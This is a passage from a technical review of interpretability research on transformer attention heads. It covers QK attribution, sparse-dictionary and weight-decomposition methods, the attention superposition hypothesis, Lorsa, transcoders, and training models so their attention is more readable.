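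In the main intervention, the researchers left the text describing a yellow banana unchanged, but weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the query-side input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling up the output of one head of either type could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that one failed check is enough for a "No". People can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 in a similar way, without doing the multiplication.

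The same heads also respond to arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", the query at "23" includes a feature for numbers that go up in steps of five, which matches the "5" in the question. The pair raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses both effects. Again, there was no clear sign that the model computes the sum before checking it. The evidence for the arithmetic case comes from attention patterns and attributions, without the interventions that support the banana case.

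One further check uses no features at all. If v is an eigenvector of W_QK with eigenvalue λ, then

v^T W_QK v = λ ‖v‖²,

so when the same direction v is present at both positions, it raises the score if λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. A head that looks for matches should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, and one that looks for mismatches should have mostly negative ones. Kamath and colleagues found that the eigenvalues lean positive in the concordance heads and negative in the discordance heads. This is valuable support because it doesn't depend on an SAE or on anyone's labels. However, it is only a tendency, and it's relevant only to the extent that the two positions represent a shared property in the same direction. As in the test for copying, individual directions can also go against the trend.

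### How much depends on the dictionary

The expansion is exact for any set of features, which is also a weakness, because a different SAE would give different directions and errors, and so a different list of terms that adds up to the same score. The algebra can't determine which list is better. Interventions help, because a feature with the wrong label or no role in the computation is unlikely to change the answer in the predicted way. But the researchers can only intervene on features that their SAE contains.

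The dictionary also affects the graph's edges. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied SAEs that keep only the 16 or 32 strongest features at each position in small Pythia models. When Li removed one feature, the next layer's SAE kept a different set of features in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of SAEs. A standard attribution graph assumes that this set stays the same, so it misses every feature that newly appears. In one pair, the graph's median error in predicting how feature strengths change was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Updating the set lowered the error to 0.121.

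Yet when Li wrote the more accurate strengths back into the model, they were worse at predicting how the removal affected its choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that entered or left the selection implied a larger change than actually occurred in the model, so some of the missed change is a product of the SAE. The problem is much smaller for SAEs without a fixed number of slots. In one such pair, features that switched on or off accounted for 5% of the squared change, compared with 73% to 84% in the other five. None of this affects a QK attribution for a single pair of positions, which uses the features active on that text, but it does affect attempts to trace those features back through earlier layers.

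### Finding feature pairs in other ways

An ordinary SAE is trained to reproduce the whole residual stream, including parts that no head in the next layer uses. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024), in *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained dictionaries specifically for attention in three layers of GPT-2 small. For each layer, they trained one network to produce the queries of all 12 heads from 2,400 features, and another to do the same for the keys. The main training objective was to reproduce the heads' attention patterns. Differences between low attention scores hardly affect this objective, since softmax turns all low scores into weights near zero.

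Multiplying the two dictionaries gives a number for every combination of query feature, key feature and head, or about 69 million numbers. Wynroe and Sharkey then trained a mask to delete as many of these as possible while keeping the attention patterns accurate. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000. The reduction is smaller than it looks, because 80% to 95% of the features in both dictionaries had stopped activating altogether, so only between about 170,000 and 2.8 million of the numbers could have mattered.

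Some of the surviving pairs made sense, such as a query feature for months with a key feature for numbers that could complete the date, but many others were opaque. The method also recovered attention to names in heads 10.0 and 10.7. In the circuit described by Wang and colleagues, head 10.0 copies names and head 10.7 suppresses them, yet the same feature pair was the most active in both. So even a correct account of why a head attends to a token can leave open whether the head will promote or suppress that token.

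Another approach is to look for the pairs in W_QK itself. One can write any matrix as a sum

W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_k^T,

where the u's are perpendicular to each other, the v's are too, and the σ's are positive numbers. This is the singular value decomposition. The score then becomes Σ_k σ_k (u_k^T x_i)(v_k^T x_j), which has at most 64 terms for a head in GPT-2 small. If each u_k and v_k happened to be a feature, W_QK would contain its own list of feature pairs.

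Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, prove this alignment in a simple case. Suppose a head should attend only when the query contains one particular feature and the key contains another, and the model's features are spread evenly in all directions. Training then leads to a rank-1 W_QK whose singular vectors u and v are exactly those two features. In a toy model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the singular vectors of a head that had to respond to 20 feature pairs also aligned with all of them. The other features became nearly perpendicular to the ones the head used.

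Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers tested the theory's prediction that a few terms of the sum should account for most of a head's preference for one position over the others. In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were usually enough for heads that help pick the right name. The effect disappeared when the researchers rotated the u's and v's at random. These results fit the theory but don't show that the directions are features. Also, a head with more feature pairs than dimensions can't have a separate term for each pair, and in the toy model the least important pairs shared one.

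In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) used these directions to trace circuits without an SAE. They measured what each earlier component writes along each direction, then removed the most important contributions one by one until the head's attention weight fell below a threshold. Because they used the weight after softmax, their method accounts for competing positions. They also had a language model describe the texts on which each contribution was strongest, and they counted the contribution as interpretable if a second model matched the description to those texts significantly more often than to random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63% of the contributions were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, which is by far the largest of the three.

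If a researcher already has a property in mind, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, offer a more direct method. Take a head that picks out the fruits when a prompt lists various items and then asks for fruits. Collect its query q at the end of many such prompts, along with its keys k for items that match the request and for items that don't. Then compute

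ΔC = E[q k^T | match] − E[q k^T | no match],

where E is the average over the examples. Whatever the two sets of keys have in common cancels out. The singular vectors of ΔC show which directions in the query and key vectors carry the property, and its rank shows how many there are. In toy attention heads that the researchers trained on known properties, the method found the correct number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties apart.

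In Llama 3.1-8B, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, corresponded to a single direction. Lee and colleagues then took the keys of two items, one from the requested category and one other, and swapped their components along these five directions. This moved some of the attention to the other item, far more than swapping along five random directions did. Not all of the attention moved, so the head must also use other information.

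They also studied prompts that place nine objects in lettered boxes and then ask, for example, which box the jam is in. A head could find the box from the jam's position in the list or from the word "jam". Position took up two or three directions, and the object's identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

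The method also splits each score into a part due to position, a part due to the object and a remainder that is still unexplained. The split isn't unique. A change of basis R among the queries and keys leaves every score unchanged but turns ΔC into R ΔC R^(-1), which has the same rank but generally different singular vectors. Each part's share of a score can therefore change even though the head computes the same thing. A greater limitation is that the researcher has to think of the property beforehand. Lee and colleagues could test whether a head uses categories, but their method would not have found the concordance heads unless someone had thought to look for them.

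### From one prompt to a rule

Even a correct list of terms for one text may not predict what the head does on the next. Luger and colleagues found an example in a head that links the parts of a year. Claude's tokeniser splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. QK attribution on individual examples paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits after it. This pairing suggests that the head works for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had indicated a cutoff. The multiple-choice heads raise a similar concern, since none of the texts that most strongly activated one of these heads were multiple-choice questions.

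One response is to compute f_m^T W_QK f_n for every pair of features in the dictionary, without running the model. This gives the token table with features in place of embeddings. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, built such tables for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models, pairing the features of each layer with the heads of the next. They applied softmax to each row, as if every feature in the dictionary were a separate position competing for attention. They called a feature a query specialist if, in some head, ten key features received more than 95% of its attention, and a key hub if the ten query features that favoured it most gave it over 25% of their attention on average.

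To check these labels, Liu and Deng took texts where the labelled features were most active and compared the effect of removing them from the stream with that of removing unlabelled features of similar size at the same positions. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention far more than removing an unlabelled feature, with median ratios of 43 to 2,161 across the tests. For key hubs, the ratios were 9 to 37. A table made from weights can therefore identify features that steer a given head's attention on real text.

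But these experiments don't test the individual pairs. Removing a query specialist shows that the feature matters to the head, but not that the head attended to the ten key features at the top of that feature's row. The simulated softmax also makes features compete even though they may never occur in the same text. In the answer-selection head that Luger and colleagues examined, the query feature for answering a multiple-choice question was never active together with the key feature for classifying sentiment, so a large table entry for that pair would not affect the model's output.

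## The view that the head is the wrong unit

Liu and Deng's feature tables, like token tables and most ablations, describe one head at a time. But designers set the number of heads before training, at 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, and all of a layer's computation has to fit into them. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, training fits more units into a layer than it has heads by spreading individual units over several heads. The idea comes from MLP layers, which seem to represent more features than they have neurons. If attention layers do something similar, a description of one head covers fragments of several units, and researchers need another way to divide up the layer.

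### How two heads could hold three rules

The first demonstration, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, used one-layer toy transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. These skip-trigrams shared a source token but called for different outputs depending on the current token, as "keep ... in" calls for "mind" and "keep ... at" calls for "bay". A single head mixes up such rules because its OV matrix acts only on the source token, as *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* notes. When there were more of these rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads.

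A small example shows how this can work. Add a third phrase, "keep ... under wraps", and suppose that the layer has only two heads. From "in", head 1 puts 0.8 of its attention on "keep" and head 2 puts none. From "at" it is the other way round, and from "under" each head puts 0.6 on "keep". The rest of the attention goes to a start marker and has no effect. With full attention on "keep", head 1 would add 5 to the logit of "mind", −5 to "bay" and 2.5 to "wraps". Head 2 would add −5, 5 and 2.5. The two heads together then have these effects:

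| Current token | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| "at" | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| "under" | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The right word always gains the most, although "wraps" also gains 2 in the two cases where it is wrong. Each head contributes a table of rank 1, so two heads can't produce a table of rank 3, which is what they would need for only the three correct entries to be non-zero. But to predict the right word, the model only has to score it above the others.

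After "under", head 1 adds 3 to "mind" and only 1.5 to "wraps". Anyone who studied it alone would conclude that it promotes "mind" there, but head 2 cancels that 3. Anthropic warned against studying heads in isolation for this reason.

In January 2024, Anthropic reported a second toy model. The researchers generated five artificial heads with random attention patterns and random OV weights, most of them zero, and trained a model to reproduce their combined output with two heads. Training could only adjust how the five patterns were mixed into two, and how the five sets of OV weights were mixed into two. The model arranged the five heads in a regular geometric layout, much as earlier toy models had arranged features that outnumbered their dimensions. When the OV weights were dense, there was usually no sign of superposition. The setup also leaves out a difficult part of real attention, computing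 the patterns from queries and keys, and mixes ready-made patterns instead. The experiment shows that superposition could be useful to a model, but real heads may not be able to produce the necessary patterns.

### Features of a whole layer's output

One way to avoid depending on heads is to decompose a whole layer's output. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, stacked the averaged value vectors r^h of all the heads in a layer, before multiplication by W_O, into one long vector. They trained an SAE on these vectors, so a single feature could draw on several heads.

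Each feature direction d then splits into one slice d^h per head, and head h's share of the feature is

‖d^h‖ / Σ_k ‖d^k‖.

One can also trace a feature's activation on a particular text back to its sources. Leaving out constants, the SAE computes the activation at position i as a dot product between the stacked vector and a learned vector w, and sets negative results to zero. Cutting w into slices as well, and writing out each r^h, gives

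Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (w^h)^T W_V^h x_j,

with one term for every head and every earlier position.

Kissane and colleagues trained such an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 small. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. Replacing a layer's output with the SAE's version preserved 76% to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, where 0% means predictions no better than with the output replaced by zeros. They sampled 30 features per layer and judged 80% of them interpretable. The SAE for the one layer they tried in Gemma-2B, a larger model, did less well, with 90 active features, 75% of the benefit preserved, and 66% of features judged interpretable.

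Many features tracked context, such as "this sentence is a question" or "this text is about pets". Hundreds of others each predicted one token by induction. In a two-layer model, for example, one feature was active when "board" had followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 places where that pattern occurred but the feature stayed off. They checked all 68 by hand, and "board" was a poor prediction in each, often because some other token was a better candidate for repetition.

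These SAEs decompose a layer's output into interpretable features, and the terms in the sum show which positions the output came from. But they take the attention weights A^h_ij as given, so they can't explain why the heads attended to those positions. Jermyn and colleagues add that the heads contributing to a feature vary from prompt to prompt. Adding such features to attribution graphs improved the graphs less than they had hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

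Features that draw on several heads are weak evidence of attention superposition on their own, though some researchers count them as evidence. SAE training encourages merging things that usually happen together. If two heads independently respond to the same word, training favors one feature that covers both over two separate ones, even if each head is perfectly interpretable alone.

### Multi-token transcoders

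Jermyn and colleagues wanted units that also describe how information moves. They first tried replacing an attention layer with a much wider one, which had many more heads and a penalty that favoured simple ones. The penalty had to separate unrelated rules without breaking up a single rule that involves many directions. They used

[‖W_QK‖_* ‖W_OV‖_*]^β, with β between 1/2 and 1,

summed over heads, where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the σ's in its singular value decomposition).

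To see why β needs these limits, let all the singular values be 1 and β be 3/4. If one head holds ten unrelated skip-trigrams, both matrices have rank 10 and the penalty is (10 × 10)^(3/4), or about 32. Ten separate heads have a penalty of 1 each, for a total of 10, and splitting gives the lower total whenever β is above 1/2. An induction rule that matches on ten directions and moves information along another ten also has a penalty of about 32 in a single head. But any of the ten matches may have to move any of the ten kinds of information, so splitting the rule into rank-1 heads takes 100 of them, for a total penalty of 100. Keeping the rule in one head gives the lower penalty whenever β is below 1.

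Jermyn and colleagues found heads for particular skip-trigrams in the wide layers, and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were still messy. They blamed this mainly on poorly optimised training and turned to a simpler method that reuses the original model's attention patterns.

They call the new method a multi-token transcoder. Each of its features f has an activation a_j at every source position j, which an encoder computes from the residual stream there. The feature also has a list of numbers ℓ_h, called its head loadings, which combine the original heads' patterns into a pattern of its own. At position i, the feature's activation becomes

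Σ_j (Σ_h ℓ_h A^h_ij) a_j,

and the transcoder multiplies this by a learned output direction. Adding up the results for all features should reproduce what the attention layer writes, or alternatively the residual stream after the whole layer.

Because the loadings can be negative, a feature can have a pattern that no single head could produce. Suppose one head attends to the current token and another to the previous token, with loadings of 1 and −1. The feature's activation is then a_i − a_(i−1), which is zero if the property is present at both positions and positive if it has just appeared. Many of the trained features had this form, though the researchers weren't sure what it was for.

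In transcoders with 100,000 features trained on an 18-layer transformer, one feature attended to anything that broke a pattern, such as an occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracked negative sentiment that was about to be reversed, and changed sign when the reversal came. Features with similar head loadings often did related things, such as induction in code or tracking the position within a clause.

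To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same reconstruction error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also attended more often between unrelated tokens. They took these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Redundancy could explain part of the gap. If two induction heads both move the same information, a feature tied to one head can reproduce only half of the layer's output, so the single-head version needs two features where the free version needs one. That would account for a factor of two even if every unit were easy to read in a single head. Redundancy doesn't so easily explain the unrelated attention, which we would expect if the heads are mixtures and combining them gives a cleaner pattern.

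Another question is whether what a feature moves and where it moves it should be learned together. In one test, an ordinary SAE chose the features and a transcoder had to move each one through a single head. This did slightly better than a single-head transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise it was comparable or worse, and its features were harder to interpret. So the properties that are convenient for describing the residual stream don't seem to be quite the ones that heads move.

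Unlike SAE features, transcoder features have visible activity both on the tokens they read from and on the tokens they write to. Their attention patterns are still mixtures of the original heads' patterns, though, and the method can't explain how those heads computed them. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as the main remaining problem and started work on a separate method for it, called QK diagonalization.

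They also looked for units that span more than one layer. They trained one SAE on the value vectors of the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both layers together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed only about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention representations extend across layers. But much of what is in the residual stream at layer 4 is still there at layer 10. If the values in both layers contain the same fact about a token, a joint dictionary needs one feature for it and two separate dictionaries need two, which by itself would save about half. The result shows that the layers share information, but not that their heads compute something together.

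### Lorsa

The OpenMOSS team made the wide replacement layer work. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call theirs Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. Each of its heads computes one number at position i,

z_i = Σ_j A_ij w_v^T x_j,

and writes z_i w_o, where w_v and w_o are single directions. Its OV matrix w_o w_v^T therefore has rank 1. Unlike a transcoder, Lorsa learns its own attention patterns. At each position, only the heads with the largest values of z contribute.

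A Lorsa layer for Pythia-160M has about 6,000 heads, compared with 12 in the original layer, and 64 are active per token. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has about 32,000 heads, compared with 32, and 128 are active per token. Giving every head its own full query and key matrices would take too many resources, so groups of heads share them. As a result, each layer has 96 distinct attention patterns for Pythia and 256 for Llama.

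Many Lorsa heads resemble known heads but are more specialised. Some perform induction only for "you", only for surnames or only in Italian. He and colleagues also found heads for acronyms, for the next number in a sequence and for copy suppression. Others attend from every later token back to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction.

Llama's arithmetic shows how such units can combine. When the prompt is "36+62=", three heads respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads respond to the second number. One is active for numbers from 38 to 63, one for numbers from 55 to 99, and one for numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62.

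To measure how readable Lorsa heads are, He and colleagues had GPT-4o describe a head and then predict its activity from the description. They compared the prediction scores with those of SAE features in 24 tests on Pythia. Lorsa did significantly better in six, worse in three, and about the same in 15.

They also traced each Lorsa head back to the original heads of Pythia. For about half of the Lorsa heads, a single original head supplied more than 90% of the output. About a quarter needed two original heads to reach that level, an eighth needed three, and an eighth needed more than three. The paper's main text gives the share of Lorsa heads that span several original heads as about 25%, which fits these figures only if those that need two are left out. Under the 90% threshold, even a Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head counts as needing more than one.

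Another result suggests that single heads' attention patterns work nearly as well as newly learned ones for reconstructing the layer's output. With the original query and key matrices, Lorsa left 12.4% of the variance in that output unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned new matrices from scratch. This may still be compatible with the transcoder result, because Jermyn and colleagues held the error fixed and counted features, whereas He and colleagues held the number of active heads fixed and measured the error.

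Lorsa doesn't fully explain attention patterns either. It replaces 12 full-sized QK matrices with 96, and someone still has to work out which features each one matches. Shrinking the queries and keys below their original size made the reconstruction much worse. Heads in a group share a QK matrix, so they aren't fully independent, and some groups had no obvious theme. Most of the Lorsa heads were never active. He et al. looked for pairs of heads that compose across layers, as in the induction circuit, but found none.

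In attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa, each unit writes along a single direction. This separates behaviours that are mixed together in one head, and it can reunite a behaviour spread over several heads. But Luger and colleagues point out that it also splits up a behaviour that needs many directions. Copying, for example, becomes hundreds of units for "you", "board" and so on, though it might be better understood as one.

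### Cutting up the weights

All three methods train a new network with a different form from the original and then study the new network. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to relate the resulting account to the parameters that do the computing. Their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the original network and produces the rank-one weight pieces described earlier. It works roughly as follows:

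1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces u v^T plus a small remainder. The sum always equals the original matrix, and there may be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. Train a second network to estimate, for every token, how much the model needs each piece. The estimate g runs from 0 (not needed) to 1 (needed in full).
3. Penalise the total of these estimates, so that the model needs few pieces at a time. A further penalty discourages pieces that it needs very often.
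4. Scale each piece by a number between its g and 1. A piece with g = 1 must stay intact, while one with g = 0 can be weakened or removed. The model's output should hardly change.
5. Choose some of these numbers at random, and others by searching for the combination that damages the output most.

The search in step 5 is the adversarial part. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so testing only that case would suggest that the model needs neither. Removing just one changes the logit by 5, and the search can do this with either piece, so the method has to mark both as needed.

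Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a single prompt, "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they looked for a small set of pieces that could produce this prediction, without the adversarial search, they found six. These suggested a simple explanation, in which attention carries femaleness forward from "princess" and an MLP recognises that "lost" is likely to have an object. With only these pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the search could restore any of the pieces discarded as irrelevant, to whatever degree was most damaging, the probability fell below 0.0005. With the search included from the start, the method kept 150 pieces, and the worst-case probability was 0.443.

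The decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces across the 24 weight matrices of the 67-million-parameter model, and an average token needs 205 of them. Allowing the method more pieces didn't increase the number it used, whereas dictionaries for activations tend to split features further as they grow. With all the pieces but without the remainders, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the pieces that had a non-zero g, it was 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training.

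The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one. After the adversary had searched for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, by which point the predictions had been destroyed. So some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces still matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a strong enough adversary can also exploit random noise in unused weights, but they want the decomposition to be considerably more robust than it is.

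### Three behaviours in one attention layer

The layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all six heads. The vector u in a query piece therefore has a slice for each head, and so does the u in a key piece. For head h,

W_QK^h = Σ_c Σ_c' v_c (u_c^h · u_c'^h) v_c'^T,

where c runs over query pieces and c' over key pieces. The directions v that the pieces read are the same for every head, and only the dot product in the middle changes. If a pair has a large dot product in several heads, they all match the same two properties.

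Most query and key pieces in the model's second layer had some weight in every head. This alone doesn't mean much, since nothing in the training objective keeps a piece within one head. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore looked at what particular pairs of query and key pieces do.

The query and key pieces behind the model's attention to recent tokens are needed at 96.7% and 99.8% of positions, respectively, so they act almost like a constant preference for short distances. Their interaction is strongest in a head that places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, but it also occurs in several other heads. Subtracting the pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had a moderate or large amount of it.

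They then asked whether these heads all move the same information, which would make them copies of each other. The subspaces the heads read from overlapped about as much as random subspaces, or slightly less. The heads also wrote to largely different subspaces. Together they may move more of the previous token's vector than one head could, though the differences from the random baseline were small.

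The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common words, such as "the" and "and". The model needs that key piece on about 16% of tokens. The pair draws attention back to the last boundary in the text. One head can attend to boundaries many tokens back, two attend to those a few tokens back, and another attends only weakly to very recent ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this helps the model close brackets, continue lists and keep track of quotations. They inferred this behaviour from the scores on example texts and didn't test it by removing the pair.

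The third behaviour picks out phrases such as "it is" and "there are". A query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". It responds just as strongly after "she" or "they", but it matters mostly when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, because a query piece affects the score only if a matching key piece is active earlier. One such key piece responds to "it", and another mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". The match is rather crude, since a verb may attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Nearly all of this happens in one head, with a little in a second.

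### Tying the pieces to activations

The adversarial method evaluates its pieces mainly by their effect on the model's final output, which is many layers removed from a matrix in the middle of a deep model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) instead requires the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. It also ties each piece to a feature by using a single sparse code both to reconstruct the residual stream, as an SAE does, and to switch the pieces on and off. Piece c is active at a token if feature c is, and the matrix's output is approximately the sum of the terms u_c v_c^T x over the active pieces.

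The paper compares the two methods on one matrix in each of three models. A language model received five texts, four that activated one piece and one that activated a different piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | New method | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 |

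In the Qwen matrix, removing the pieces most relevant to one chosen feature also changed that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random pieces, by the paper's measure. For the adversarial method, the figure was 0.9 times.

The comparison may be unfair to the adversarial method, which Bushnaq and colleagues designed to decompose all of a small model's matrices together. The new method drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, after the corresponding training terms had mixed or harmful effects in tests. Its pieces are easier to read, but that requirement ruled out neat explanations like the six-piece account of "princess".

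The new method, applied to all of GPT-2 small, found pieces for most steps of Wang and colleagues' name-copying circuit. In one induction head, a query piece responds to names and a key piece responds to tokens that follow names. Removing both suppresses the induction pattern. Removing a similar pair from an S-Inhibition head greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were less specific than the circuit requires. The induction head's key piece, for example, indicates "after a name", but the task requires "after John". The smaller units in this case lie inside the familiar heads, so they refine the head-by-head account of the circuit rather than overturn it.

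### Has anyone found a case in a real model?

In 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, still suspected that some units are spread over several heads, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model. The two statements are compatible because the earlier evidence consists of averages over thousands of features, which can favour the hypothesis without identifying any particular case.

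Luger and colleagues would accept as evidence, for example, a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are examined together. They would also accept a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it attends strongly. A group of heads that jointly track line length doesn't qualify, because each head makes sense alone. They also doubt that existing toy models capture anything that happens in real heads.

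The decomposition results don't meet this standard. The previous-token pair acts in several heads, but the strongest is easily recognisable as a previous-token head from its attention pattern. The "it is" behaviour is nearly confined to one head. Lorsa's unit for repeating "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, but both are recognisable induction heads. The boundary behaviour comes closer to the standard, because its range differs between heads and one head's role in it is unclear. In most of the heads, though, the attention to punctuation is visible without decomposition. The model is also far smaller than those Luger and colleagues have in mind.

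The hypothesis combines two claims, that a layer has more units than heads and that single units are spread over several heads. Either can hold without the other. Several heads may do the same job, as Singh and colleagues found with induction heads, which spreads a unit over those heads without adding more units to the layer. One head can also do several unrelated jobs on its own by writing to different directions. Most of the evidence so far supports one claim or the other, while the toy models require both.

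In the "keep" example, head 1 wrongly raised "mind" after "under", and head 2 cancelled the error. Researchers could look for this pattern in a real model by searching for heads in the same layer that regularly cancel part of each other's output on the same texts. They would then need to show that no simple rule describes either head over a broad range of text, that a simple rule does describe their sum, and that changing the sum alters the model's predictions as the rule implies. Weight pieces that extend across heads would be a good place to start. Bushnaq and colleagues haven't yet studied how later layers use these heads' output. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the previous-token pair is one unit spread over several heads or several separate units that happen to attend by the same rule.

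## The view that models should be trained to be readable

Weight decomposition and wide replacement layers both start from a model already trained in the usual way. That training rewards only accurate predictions. A model may predict equally well with one head per job or with every job spread over ten heads, and ordinary training doesn't favour the version a person could follow. Some researchers therefore want to change the training or the architecture.

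*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two small models that add two-digit numbers, each with four layers and one head per layer. One was trained ordinarily and the other with a penalty on attention connections, and both get the sums right. In the ordinary model, attention is spread so widely that the patterns hardly reveal a method. In the penalized model, each digit of the answer attends in the first layer to the digits that the model has to add, and in the second layer to the carry, if there is one.

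### Removing connections from a trained model

Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so in an ordinary head every position reads a little from every earlier one. Draye and colleagues add a gate g_ij for each pair of positions:

h_i = Σ_(j≤i) g_ij A_ij W_OV x_j.

The gate is 1 with probability σ(q_i^T k_j) and 0 otherwise. If the dot product is 3, the gate is open 95% of the time, and if it is −5, less than 1% of the time. The gates use the head's existing queries and keys, so they add no parameters, and training can start from an ordinary model's weights. Closed gates remove attention without redistributing it, so a head can also read nothing.

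Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at or below a target τ. It does this by minimising

Σ σ(q_i^T k_j) + λ (loss − τ),

where the sum covers every head and pair of positions. The multiplier λ rises when the loss is above the target and falls when it is below, so the model keeps losing connections until its predictions start to suffer.

The target loss for GPT-2 small was 3.50, up from 3.48 in the original model. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, it was 2.29, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets, so perplexity rose by roughly 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. Only 0.22% of the connections remained in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo. In GPT-2, that leaves each head with at most about nine connections over a text of 64 tokens. Training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo on a single GPU.

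Draye and colleagues measured readability by counting the heads, or the individual connections, that account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals. Sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to continue a repeated string of letters, while the original needed 61. The drop in heads is more informative than the drop in connections, which is partly automatic because training had already removed nearly all connections, whereas the penalty doesn't count heads.

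They also built attribution graphs for both versions of GPT-2. When the prompt is "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" promote the answer "small". In the sparse model, five late heads carry 80% of this effect, compared with more than forty heads in the original. All five read from "large" and write at the final position. Features for the quotation marks contribute most to the heads' queries, and features for "opposite" and "large" contribute most to their keys.

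Draye and colleagues consider this consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using QK attribution. In Haiku, however, the "opposite" features were on the query side, so the two models seem to match different things. Sparse attention narrows down which positions a head reads from, but it doesn't simplify W_OV, so we still need features to describe what the head moves.

### Making the values readable

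*Legible-by-Construction* leaves queries and keys alone and changes the value vector to

v_j = σ(W_V x_j).

Each coordinate now lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the degree to which some property is present at position j. The head averages these numbers over the positions it attends to, and W_O can still turn the result into any output. A small penalty on v keeps most coordinates near 0, and another on v(1 − v) pushes each coordinate towards 0 or 1.

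The sigmoid prevents the model from lowering the penalty on v just by rescaling W_V and W_O. Without it, the model could halve every value and double W_O without changing the head's output, so the penalty would achieve nothing.

An earlier design constrained the heads' outputs so that they would translate directly into vocabulary items. It failed because the heads learned to promote tokens according to how common they are, so their outputs were easy to read but contained no information about the context.

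The study trained a model with 125 million parameters for each design. When every head used the new values and both penalties applied, the model correctly predicted the last word of 23.1% of passages in the LAMBADA test, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary model. On a grammar test, the two models scored 80.3% and 80.7%. Each design was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. Perplexity on LAMBADA differed more, at 146 compared with 109 for the ordinary model.

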